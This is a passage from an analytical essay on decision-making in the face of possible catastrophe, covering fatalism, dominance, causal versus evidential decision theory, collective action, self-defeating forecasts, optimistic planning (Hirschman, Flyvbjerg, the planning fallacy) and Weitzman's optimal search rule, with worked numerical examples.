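Londoners revived the argument during the bombing of the Second World War, as Dummett recalls in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). When the siren sounded, some argued that you were either going to be killed by a bomb or not. If you were, any precautions would fail, and if you weren't, you didn't need them. People even said that a particular bomb either had your number on it or didn't.

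Dummett accepts that if you are going to be killed in the raid, your precautions will fail, but he rejects the fatalist's claim that if you are going to survive, they are unnecessary. Suppose a man goes to the shelter and survives, and a bomb flattens his empty house. The fatalist says that since the man was not going to be killed, he would not be killed even if he took no precautions. This follows in a weak sense of "if", but in that sense it can also be true that he would be killed if he took no precautions. Both statements can be true because he does take them. So the fatalist's statement doesn't show that the shelter was useless.

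An example with invented numbers shows how this mistake can affect a decision. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of being killed if she stays in bed and a 0.2% chance if she goes to the shelter. She values a night in bed at 1 and her life at 1,000. Whether she is killed or survives, she would rather have spent the night in bed. Yet going to the shelter raises her expected utility by 7, because the lower risk of death is worth 8 and the night in bed is worth only 1.

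She can avoid the mistake by using states that her choice doesn't affect, such as where the bombs fall. She is better off in the shelter if a bomb hits her house, but better off at home if one hits the shelter. Neither act is best in every state, so she has to estimate the odds.

The fatalist would be right that taking shelter makes no difference if the bomb were big enough to destroy both the house and the shelter. Chrysippus also allowed for such cases, and gave the example of Socrates being fated to die on a certain day whatever he does. "We are doomed" can mean either that the catastrophe will come whatever people do or that it will come because of what they will probably do. A forecast of 90% alone doesn't show which is the case.

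### Dominance and disarmament

One act dominates another if it does better in every state. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show why that isn't always a good enough reason to choose it, in an example from his book *The Logic of Decision* that *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) recounts. With invented utilities, the choice might look like this:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
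| **Stay armed** | −100 | 20 |
| **Disarm** | −80 | 30 |

Disarming is better in both columns. But suppose the weapons deter attack, so that the chance of war is 10% with them and 50% without. Staying armed then has an expected value of 8, and disarming has an expected value of −25.

Jeffrey concluded that the argument for the dominant act needs an extra premise, that the probability of each state is the same whichever act you perform. If the chance of war is 10% either way, disarming is better, by 19 to 8. He noted that supporters of disarmament could defend the premise by claiming that weapons cause as many wars by accident as they deter. (On these figures they need less than that, because disarming remains better as long as it leaves the chance of war below 20%.) But they do have to argue about what causes wars, which can't be settled from the table alone.

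Work to prevent a catastrophe nearly always looks bad in a table like this. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the people who worked on prevention would have enjoyed those years more doing something else. Doing nothing therefore dominates prevention, but only because the table leaves out the one benefit prevention is supposed to have, which is making the catastrophe less likely.

### When an act is only bad news

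Jeffrey's premise compares the probability of each state given each act, as evidential decision theorists do. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) says that Jeffrey built his system to handle, without causal notions, states that depend on acts. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act would bring about, can reach a different answer when something else causes both the act and the outcome.

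The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, applies this idea to a smoker who is thinking of quitting. Suppose she has a 30% chance of carrying the bad version of the gene. With it, she has a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. Without it, the chances are 50% and 1%. Smoking does no harm in this example, but her chance of cancer is still 9.3% given that she continues and 2.5% given that she quits, because continuing is a sign of the gene.

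Quitting comes out ahead by 1.8 if she uses those conditional probabilities with Jeffrey's utilities. It would be evidence of better health but wouldn't improve her health. If she knew she had the bad gene, continuing would be ahead by 4.2, and if she knew she had the good one, by 4.96.

Survival can work the same way. Suppose a country is equally likely to be fragile or stable. If it is fragile, 80% of households hoard food and the country has a 70% chance of collapse. If it is stable, 20% hoard and the chance is 10%. One household's hoarding doesn't affect whether the country collapses, and it is worth 1 to that household either way. Before a householder decides, she puts the chance of collapse at 40%. The chance is 58% given that she hoards and 22% given that she doesn't.

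A causal theorist would hoard, since her hoarding can't cause the country to collapse. If a collapse counts as a loss of 100 units, an evidential theorist who uses these figures would not hoard, because hoarding is associated with 36 more units of expected loss. Joyce (2009) states the causal theorist's rule for such cases, which is to ignore any value an act has only as evidence.

Evidential theorists can reply that the householder probably knows how anxious she is before she decides. If people in fragile countries hoard because they are anxious, her anxiety is already evidence that her country is fragile, and filling the cupboard gives her no further evidence. Jeffrey doubted that the smoker faced a real decision, because she would only be finding out what her genes had already determined she would do. Fusco argues, from assumptions both sides have accepted, that the causal theorist's probabilities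 become equal to the evidential ones once an agent takes into account what she would learn by acting.

The theory is therefore unsettled, but the causal reading seems right for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Refusing to hoard just to keep the forecast low would suppress a warning without reducing the danger.

An act can be evidence about its own effects, and then even a causal theorist has reason to consider that evidence. Joyce discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which things would be better if you shot King Alfred, but people willing to pull the trigger tend to have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Egan meant this as a counterexample to causal decision theory, since before choosing you may think you probably don't have the lesion. Drastic schemes for averting a catastrophe could be similar. If recklessness draws people to these schemes and also makes people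 bungle them, someone who finds herself about to carry one out should lower her estimate of its chances of success.

### Pessimism about yourself

A planner's own later choices are hard to classify as acts or states, because she will make them but may not be able to settle them now. The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) with the original version, from 1978.

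A student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, somebody else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will not write them.

Actualists say she should decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Both sides agree about what she can do, but they disagree about whether she may treat her future laziness as a fact to plan around.

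The main objection to possibilism is that if the professor does the first thing it says she ought to do, which is to agree to write the comments, the worst outcome follows, because she won't write them. Possibilists answer that she ought to agree and write the comments, but that, given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. They can also accept that a friend should advise her to decline, since the friend also has to do what is best given that the professor won't write them.

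Actualism seems to let people escape their duties just by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today.

In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter hold that Professor Procrastinate ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write. She cannot do both, but if she did say yes and write, it would not be true that she would fail to write after saying yes, so she would have had no duty to say no. This removes the contradiction, but she still has to decide which answer to give the student.

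In practice she would have only a probability to go on. Suppose the three results are worth 10, 6 and 0. She should then agree if her chance of writing the comments is above 60%. (*Probabilism* defends a position between actualism and possibilism for people who think the future is open, so that there may be no settled fact about what she would freely do.)

Theorists of rational choice describe three ways of planning in such a situation. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best today without asking whether she will follow it. A sophisticated planner predicts her later choices and picks the best first step given those predictions. A resolute planner picks a plan and carries it out because she picked it, even if something else has become more tempting. Edward McClennen defended resolute planning in 1990. The naive professor agrees and gets 0, the sophisticated one declines and gets 6,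 and the resolute one agrees, writes the comments and gets 10.

Resolute planning is the best of these if she is capable of it. But she can't become resolute just by deciding to be, and her record is good evidence of whether she will act next week on what she decides today. A sophisticated planner who knows she is unreliable can look for a better first step. For example, if the professor arranges for a colleague to take over on Wednesday if she hasn't finished, and the colleague taking over is worth 5, she should agree as long as her chance of finishing is above 20%.

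If Nadia fears she would lose heart halfway through the twenty-five-year project, she could do something similar by splitting it into stages that produce something useful every five years, so that she would lose less by giving up. She should also be wary of a low opinion of herself that she never tests. A professor who always declines will never find out that she has become more reliable, but she could agree to read a two-page abstract and see whether she does it.

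### Pessimism about other people

Most preventable catastrophes take more than one person to prevent. Suppose six people can each join a shared effort or take a safe option. The effort is worth 10 to each of them if everyone joins, but those who join get nothing if anyone stays out. The safe option is always worth 4. Joining is worthwhile for each person only if the chance that all five others join is above 40%.

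This takes a lot of trust. If the others decide independently and each joins with probability q, the chance that all five join is q⁵, which is above 40% only when q is above about 83%. Someone who thinks each of the others is 80% likely to join would expect 3.3 from joining, so she should take the safe option. With twenty others, she would need to be 96% confident that each would join.

If all six think this way, nobody joins and everybody gets 4. Each of them then sees that none of the others joined, which seems to confirm her doubts, and next time she will doubt them more. If each had been 85% confident in each of the others, joining would have been worth 4.4 on average, more than the 4 from not joining, so all six would have joined and got 10. Both results are stable, because nobody can do better by changing her choice alone.

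The dispute about evidence also affects this choice. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the group is bold, with each member 95% likely to join, and a 60% chance that it is timid, with each member 50% likely to join. The chance that the five others all join is about 33%. But one member's own decision to join would be evidence that the group is bold, which would raise her estimate to about 45%. A causal theorist would take the safe option, while an evidential theorist would join. If six evidential theorists reasoned this way, they would each get 10, although none of them would have caused the others to join.

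Groups can escape the bad result without settling the theory by changing the game. If five members out of six were enough for the effort to succeed, each member would need only about 64% confidence in each of the others, rather than 83%. If instead people who joined a failed effort got back 2, the figure would be 76%. Members could also pledge to join only if everyone else pledges, so that nobody risks anything by pledging first.

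Whether the others decide independently also matters. If the five others will all copy the same respected person, a member needs only 40% confidence in that person. A planner who instead multiplies five separate probabilities will be far too pessimistic.

### A simulated catastrophe

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a more complicated version of this game, which Milinski and colleagues tested in 2008. Each player in a group of six started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

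Most groups missed the target. Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, only about half reached it.

If a group met the target by splitting the cost equally, each member paid €20 and kept €20. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50% and €4 when it was 90%. Missing the target was therefore sensible at 10% and no great loss at 50%, but at 90% it was a large loss that every group could have avoided.

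Suppose each player could pay only an equal share or nothing, and the group needed all six shares. At a 90% risk, a player who paid could expect to end up with €20 if all the others paid and €2 if they didn't, while a player who paid nothing could expect €4. She should then pay if she thought there was more than an 11% chance that all the others would, which requires about 64% confidence in each of them. Half the groups still failed, even though that is a modest level of confidence.

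Distrust may not be the only reason. In the real game a player could make up for another player's missing share, so some may have held back hoping that others would pay. The players also had only €40 at stake, and people might behave differently if their lives depended on the result. But the experiment shows that knowing about a large, avoidable danger isn't always enough to make a group avoid it.

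Talking seems to help some people. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later game experiment in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This had no effect on free riders, but it helped players who already wanted to cooperate carry on after the group had fallen behind. The result fits Pettit's suggestion that people can keep up a joint effort by openly agreeing to act hopefully.

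It also matters what people are uncertain about. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that when players knew where a dangerous threshold lay, their fear of crossing it made cooperation virtually certain. Uncertainty about the size of the damage made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was. This is probably because a player who knows the threshold can see that her own contribution may be decisive, while one who doesn't can always hope that the group will get away with contributing a little less. Anyone who thinks that catastrophe lies beyond some unknown level of warming, or of AI capability, should expect cooperation to be harder for the same reason.

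### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that nobody will join an effort can come true because people believe it, and a forecast of disaster can prove false because it frightens people into preventing the disaster. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives the example of climate scientists, whose dire warnings have encouraged investment in green technology and so made the worst outcomes less likely. If the scientists included that response in their forecasts, they might calm the fears that prompted it.

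A published forecast can usually be accurate even if it changes the risk, as a reader's comment on the post explains. Suppose the real risk is 60% minus half of whatever figure forecasters announce, because people respond more strongly to higher figures. If forecasters announce 60%, the risk falls to 30%, and if they announce 10%, it is 55%. But if they announce 40%, the risk is 40%. An accurate forecast exists whenever the risk changes smoothly with the announcement. It may not exist if forecasters can say only "disaster" or "no disaster", since people's response might make either one false.

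In the joint-effort game, by contrast, if a trusted forecaster announces that each person is 80% likely to join, nobody joins, but if she announces 85%, everybody does. Apart from the exact threshold at 83%, the only forecasts that come true are 0% and 100%, and she can make either one true by announcing it.

"We are probably doomed" can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what people take it to mean. If they hear that the danger is greater than they thought, they have more reason to cooperate. In the simplified version of Milinski's game, a player who thinks the risk of losing everything is 70% should pay only if she thinks there is at least a 43% chance that all the others will pay. If she thinks the risk is 90%, an 11% chance is enough. But if people hear that others won't do their part, they have less reason to cooperate, however great the danger is. Anyone who wants to warn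 people without discouraging them should keep the two claims separate.

The post on self-defeating predictions recommends conditional forecasts, such as a 60% risk if governments do nothing and a 30% risk if they regulate strictly. It also suggests that people disagree about AI partly because they silently assume different responses. To decide about her pension, Nadia still has to estimate how likely each response is. But a single overall figure is a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to support the regulation. Someone who accepts these forecasts and thinks strict regulation and no action are equally likely would put the overall risk at 45%, and so might someone who thinks regulation makes no difference.

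## Do plans built on favourable assumptions succeed?

A forecaster can also get the odds wrong because she needs her plan to work. Yudkowsky worries that people who rely on a doubtful assumption will start to think it likely. The economist Albert Hirschman thought it was often useful for people to overrate their chances, because they would never start if they saw every difficulty in advance. There is some evidence on both claims, though nearly all of it comes from failures that people survived.

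### Nine wrong guesses at a puzzle

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, asked people to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You without experimenting. Players normally learn how a level works by moving around in it, but Arnold had them first write down a complete solution, give each step a probability, and aim to succeed on the first try. They had to guess how any unfamiliar parts of the level worked.

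Arnold's 2024 post, *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, describes one-to-one sessions with three junior AI alignment researchers. Each looked at a hard level and decided that it was basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They didn't really believe the assumption, but each gave it a probability of about 70%. All three were wrong. Each then found a different questionable assumption, gave it about 70% too, and was wrong again. This happened a third time. The only sign of learning was that one of them went down to 60% after an earlier failure.

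If people are right 70% of the time when they say 70%, and their errors are independent, they will get all nine forecasts wrong about twice in 100,000 trials (0.3⁹). The errors may not have been independent, since all three researchers could have fallen into the same kind of trap. But even if we count the three as one person, three misses in a row should happen only 2.7% of the time. Each researcher made the second and third forecasts knowing that the earlier ones had failed, and should have allowed for that.

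The failures count against the 70%, but they don't show that the researchers chose bad plans. If each assumption had a 5% chance of being true and nothing better was available, there would still have been a 63% chance of nine failures in a row.

The researchers also had a better excuse than most planners for relying on a favourable assumption, because every level of the game has a solution. If a level seems impossible unless an assumption is true, that is real evidence for the assumption. Suppose a player first gives her assumption a 10% chance of providing the solution, and gives solutions she hasn't thought of a 40% chance. Once she remembers that there must be a solution, the probability of her assumption rises to 20% (10 out of 50). To reach 70%, she would have to give everything she hadn't thought of only about 4%. Leaving so little room for other solutions is the mistake of treating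 one favourable state as if it were all the winnable states. Outside a game there may be no solution at all, which makes the inference weaker still.

The players started out close to acceptance, since they knew, and often said, that they were using the assumption because the plan needed it. Someone who held the first position carefully would have written "10%" beside the assumption and gone ahead only if she had nothing better. The players wrote 70%, and when Arnold asked if they were ready to try again, they said yes. Someone who thinks her plan has a 70% chance of working can gain at most 30 percentage points by thinking longer, whereas at 20% she could gain up to 80.

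Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got much the same results, with forecasts as high as 90%. A later group included more experienced AI safety people, several of them more pessimistic, and Arnold thought it did better overall. One person found the correct plan on the first try, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, gave about 50% to each of three attempts and got them all wrong, which would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster one time in eight. Bob had expected surprises, but they were of such odd kinds that Bob began to doubt long-term planning altogether.

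All these numbers are tiny, and Arnold had no control group. We don't know whether the first three researchers would also have given 70% to a guess about an unfamiliar game if no plan had depended on it. An experiment could separate wishful thinking from ordinary overconfidence by asking two groups about the same guess and telling only one of them that the solution required it. The later group differed from the first in age, experience and outlook, so we can't tell which of these explains its better results.

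Baba Is You is also deliberately misleading, as Arnold acknowledges. But a level is much simpler than a research problem, and players find out immediately when they are wrong. I think the sessions are a vivid example of the habit Yudkowsky complained about, and weak evidence of how common it is.

### The case for not knowing

*The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what was then East Pakistan. The mill opened in 1953 to use the bamboo forests upriver. In its seventh year, the bamboo that supplied about 85% of its raw material flowered, which happens only once every 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead bamboo was useless because it would fall apart on the way downriver, and new shoots would take years to grow. The managers first imported pulp. Then they organised the collection of bamboo from villages across East Pakistan, cut other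 timber, and started research into faster-growing plants.

Hirschman suspected this was more than luck. He wrote that "creativity always comes as a surprise to us", so people don't count on it when they decide what to attempt. If they could see all the problems ahead but not their own ability to solve them, they would turn down projects they could have completed. He concluded that it is good for them to underestimate the problems by about as much as they underestimate themselves. He called this the hiding hand, as if a hand were hiding the difficulties.

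Suppose a project will cost 100 and bring benefits of 120 if its managers solve the problems they meet, but only 80 if they don't. A planner who foresees the problems but not the solutions expects benefits of 80, so she rejects the project. If she also underestimates the cost at 70, she goes ahead, and she gains 20 if the managers find solutions and loses 20 if they don't. Since the possible gain and loss are equal, underestimating the cost helps on average only if the managers find solutions more than half the time.

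Hirschman also thought the difficulties had to stay hidden until people had put in so much money, effort and prestige that they would rather solve them than give up. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that began at the same time and had similar financial trouble. The Groundnut Scheme collapsed within a few years. The Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda survived, and when the expected local demand did not appear, its operators built transmission lines to customers in Kenya and in smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman admitted that the station's survival didn't prove it had been a good investment, and that people who have already put in a lot may keep spending on a project they should abandon.

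His argument depends on planners really believing that the task is easy. Someone who only accepts this as a working assumption still knows about the difficulties. She could get the same benefit more safely by adding an allowance for solutions she hasn't thought of yet.

### A test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman studied only 11 projects. According to Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes", and many of the managers he interviewed thought their projects had failed. A sample like this can show that the hiding hand exists but not how often it works.

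Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested whether the hiding hand is typical, using data on 2,062 large projects, mostly roads, railways and dams, in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They compared each project's actual cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. For benefits, they compared actual with expected use, such as passengers carried or electricity generated, normally in the first year. They reasoned that if the hiding hand is typical, benefits should usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do.

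On average, costs were 39% higher than the estimates and benefits were 10% lower. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both figures for only 327 of the projects, and their shares for and against Hirschman come from those:

| Project type | Projects with both figures | For Hirschman | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roads** | 126 | 25% | 75% |
| **Dams** | 78 | 18% | 82% |
| **Rail** | 48 | 17% | 83% |
| **Bridges** | 16 | 38% | 62% |
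| **All eight types** | 327 | 22% | 78% |

Some of the 22% were striking successes. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned, but its benefits were 90% higher than planned. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein accept that such cases exist and deny only that they are typical.

In this smaller sample, costs averaged 53% over the estimate and benefits 11% under. A project with exactly those errors would break even only if its estimated benefits were about 1.7 times its estimated cost, so anyone who approves projects based on the planners' own figures may approve some that lose money.

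But a project can count towards the 78% and still have been worth building. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, and it actually costs 140 and brings 180. It counts against Hirschman, although its benefits still exceed its costs. So does a project that comes in 10% under budget with benefits 15% below forecast, even though it had no hidden extra costs. The sample also contains only projects that went ahead, so we can't use it to estimate how many good projects a better-informed planner would have refused, which is what Hirschman's argument is about.

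Using first-year benefits as the measure is a further weakness, because Hirschman was interested in projects that recover slowly. Owen Falls had many poor years, so it would probably have counted against him on this measure. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with disappointing first years tend to disappoint in later years too.

A few huge successes might also outweigh many failures. If four projects each lose 10 and a fifth gains 50, the group gains 10 overall, even though 80% of its projects failed. Flyvbjerg rejected this possibility because in his data the harmful cases had larger net effects than the helpful ones. However, his test compares results by rank, so it is a poor guide to totals when a few results are enormous. People who work on catastrophes often hope for that kind of rare, enormous success.

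Hirschman also expected planners to learn from experience and depend less on having difficulties hidden from them. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no clear change in cost overruns over time among 1,271 projects, and benefit shortfalls grew by about 0.5% a year among 625 projects. In the 327 projects with data on both, though, cost overruns fell by about 0.5% a year and benefits showed no trend. The data give little support to Hirschman's claim about learning, but they don't rule out some improvement on costs.

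### Hirschman's defenders

Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, objects to judging a qualitative insight by large-sample statistics. Sunstein was once sympathetic to this view. In *Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand* (2014), a foreword to Hirschman's book, he guessed that Hirschman would say he was describing a widespread mechanism, not offering a testable hypothesis. That is a fair defence of the article as observation. But someone deciding whether to trust in unforeseen solutions needs to know how often they arrive, and describing a mechanism doesn't establish this.

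In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) accepts that the idea can be tested but calls Flyvbjerg's version a straw man. Ika argues that it leaves out costs and benefits over a project's whole life, unintended effects, and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about most. A project can go badly over budget and still succeed. In Ika's own sample of 161 World Bank-funded projects, the hiding hand was more common than its opposite.

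Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replies that Ika's data came from project supervisors, who recalled a project and rated it on a seven-point scale. People tend to remember their projects as better than they were. Ika also counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures. That is correct, but the uneven split can't explain much of Ika's result. Random answers would give four successes for every three failures, while Ika found about four for every one among badly managed projects. Supervisors' favourable memories could explain more of the difference.

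The hiding hand wasn't typical in Ika's sample either. By Flyvbjerg's account, only 3% of the projects combined high costs with disappointing benefits, and the hiding hand was four times as common. That puts it at about 12% of the sample, a smaller share than Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found.

On unintended effects, Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects by Roger Vickerman, who found that wider benefits typically add 10–20% where they exist. Adding 20% to the average benefits of the 327 projects would bring them to 7% above the estimate, compared with a 53% overrun on costs. Wider benefits might matter more in Hirschman's kind of project. A delayed irrigation scheme in Peru, for example, became a model for dividing land into small family farms, a benefit that can't be measured by water use.

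The paper mill's later history does not support his argument. Flyvbjerg notes that the mill failed, and that even Ika calls it a disastrous development failure. The managers' ingenuity got them through the bamboo crisis but didn't make the mill a success.

### Late theses

People also misjudge tasks they have done many times and have no need to sell to anybody. Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar ones have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and if everything went as badly as it possibly could:

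| | Average forecast | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything goes well** | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| **Best guess** | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| **Everything goes badly** | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average. Four others still hadn't finished two semesters later, and the average leaves them out.

People often cite this study to show that even worst-case forecasts are too early. On average, the students finished about a week after their worst-case dates, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. It is more telling that only 48.7% finished by those dates, since nearly everyone should finish before a date that assumes everything will go as badly as possible.

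Asking students for a worst-case date didn't make their forecasts more accurate, either. The typical error was about 23 days for both the worst-case date and the best guess, because some students' worst-case dates were much too late. The best guesses were still useful for comparing students, since those who expected to take longer generally did take longer.

In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked students about everyday tasks such as writing essays and repairing a bicycle. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but finished only 37% of them on time. For the other tasks, they were 70% sure and finished 43% on time. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression. In a third study, students thought aloud as they made their forecasts. About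 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the task, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems.

The bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the new forecast. When people predicted how long somebody else would take, they tended to expect too much delay. *Backward planning* reports that later researchers have found underestimates in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks, so the evidence for the bias isn't limited to the original few dozen theses.

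The students' optimism seems to have done little harm. Four-fifths of those with a deadline for their everyday academic task met it, even though most finished later than they had predicted. A planner who faces a catastrophe can't rely on having that margin. Suppose Nadia's two projects, like the theses, take about 1.64 times as long as expected. The five-year project then takes about eight years and the twenty-five-year one about forty-one. At a hazard rate of 3% a year, the longer project now has to be worth 2.7 times as much as the shorter one to break even, instead of 1.8 times. Theses are a poor guide to how long such projects take, but any overrun in proportion to length raises the value the longer project needs to break even.

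### When there is only one attempt

Hirschman's managers had time to look for more bamboo, and Arnold's players could start the level again. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein point out that Hirschman quoted Nietzsche's maxim, "That which does not destroy me, makes me stronger". But nobody is left to become stronger after an irrecoverable error, which is one where no later choice can restore the lost value.

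Whether bold planning works better than careful planning can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a bold planner tries each idea as soon as it has a 10% chance of working, while a careful one spends all her time on a single idea and raises its chance to 30%. If failures are harmless and independent, and the bold planner has time for ten attempts, she succeeds 65% of the time. If the first failure is the catastrophe, she succeeds only 10% of the time, a third as often as the careful planner. A good record in development projects or software would therefore be weak evidence that the same optimism is wise when there is only one try.

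Hirschman's argument is stronger if the catastrophe is coming anyway and a failed attempt does no further damage. People who underestimate the difficulty then lose only their effort, and they may start useful work that more pessimistic people would have refused. But they lose more than effort if they would otherwise have found a better plan. Arnold's players might have found one if they had given their first idea a 20% chance and kept thinking.

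## What continued search for a better plan requires

The puzzle players in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* stopped thinking too early because they overrated their plans. A planner who rates her plan accurately may also stop too early, because looking for another can seem pointless if her best idea will probably fail. But economists' rule for deciding when to keep looking favours continuing when the present plan is bad.

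### When another search is worthwhile

Weitzman (1979) worked out the rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. He imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but she keeps only the best reward she finds. She also has a fallback reward that she can take if she finds nothing better. For a planner, the boxes are places to look for a better plan, and the fallback is the best plan she has found so far, which she will use if she stops searching now.

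Suppose a planner much gloomier than Nadia has a fallback plan that gives a 2% chance of survival. Searching for a better one would take time and money that she values as much as half a percentage point of survival. The search has a 10% chance of finding a plan with a 12% chance of survival, and otherwise it finds nothing. So the search will probably fail, and even if it succeeds, the new plan will probably fail too. But a 10% chance of gaining 10 points raises her chance of survival by 1 point on average, which is twice the half point she gives up by searching, so she should search.

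If a search costs c and has a probability p of finding a plan worth R, the planner should search as long as her fallback is worth less than:

z = R − c/p

Weitzman calls z the reservation price. In this example it is 12 − 0.5/0.1, or 7%:

| Chance of survival with the fallback | Average gain from searching | Gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 1.2 points | 0.7 |
| **2%** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **5%** | 0.7 | 0.2 |
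| **7%** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **9%** | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The worse her present plan is, the more she stands to gain by searching. Pessimism is a reason to stop only when it concerns what the search might find. If she thought she had a 4% chance of finding the 12% plan, searching would gain her only 0.4 points on average, and she should stop. She should also stop if the best plan she could hope to find had a 5% chance of success, because a 10% chance of gaining 3 points is worth only 0.3 points.

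Repeated failure can make her pessimistic about both. Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but a planner who has searched five times without success has some evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that a 12% plan is within reach and that it isn't. If it is, each search has a 20% chance of finding it. Her first search has a 10% chance of success, her third has 7.8%, her fifth has 5.8% and her sixth has 4.9%. With a 2% fallback, she needs at least a 5% chance of success to justify another search, so she should stop after five failures. With a 5% fallback, she should stop after three. Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of such learning rules.

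Reservation prices also determine where to look first. In Weitzman's example, a research department is considering two ways of making the same product more cheaply. Alpha would save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing, and it costs more to develop and takes twice as long. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because it won't have to pay for alpha if omega works and can still turn to alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

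This favours trying long shots early, but only if there will be time to try something else afterwards. If the department could develop just one technology, it should choose alpha. A planner who expects the catastrophe soon may likewise have time for only one search, and she should then prefer one that is likely to bring a modest improvement.

Some searches are dangerous. Weitzman noted in a footnote that his model can cover a search that might cause a catastrophic accident and wipe out every reward. If our planner's search had a 10% chance of doing that, its reservation price would fall from 7% to about 3%. With a 2% fallback she should still go ahead, because she has little to lose. But that 2% has to include the effect of other people's work. If their efforts already give humanity a 20% chance of survival, a 10% risk of ending everything lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, which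 is more than the search could add on average even if she had no fallback.

### Too many places to look

Under some of the cautious rules, a planner would never start searching. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, Auster and Che (2025) point out that someone who uses maximin opens no boxes, because in the worst case they are all empty. They therefore study minimax regret, the rule that favoured treating Hansson's dying lake. Someone who follows it often searches when there are only a few boxes, but becomes less likely to start as the number of similar boxes grows.

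In the worst case for her, there is at most one prize, and it lies in the box she is least likely to open. Suppose one of 50 identical-looking boxes holds a prize worth 12, and each box costs 0.5 to open. She would have to open 25.5 boxes on average to find it, at a cost of 12.75, so she would give up even though she was sure the prize was there. Someone who maximised expected utility and gave each box an independent 10% chance of holding a prize would open the first one.

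Auster and Che's model concerns shoppers more than people facing a catastrophe, but a planner with a long list of equally vague ideas may face a similar difficulty. They suggest making the options less alike, for instance with recommendations or by making some easier to inspect. An experienced colleague's guess about where to start may help even if it is only slightly better than chance.

### Measuring progress when the odds are tiny

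A planner may accept that she should keep working and still find it hard to care whether her chance of survival is 0.01% or 0.02%. Yudkowsky addresses this problem with a measure he calls "dignity", which tracks progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit, so going from 0.01% to 0.02% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%.

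*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky's proposal to change the goal from surviving to raising the log-odds of survival might keep people going. A planner discouraged by tiny odds can make progress towards the new goal however bad the odds are. She doesn't need to persuade herself that success is likely, which would be dangerous and would distort her forecasts.

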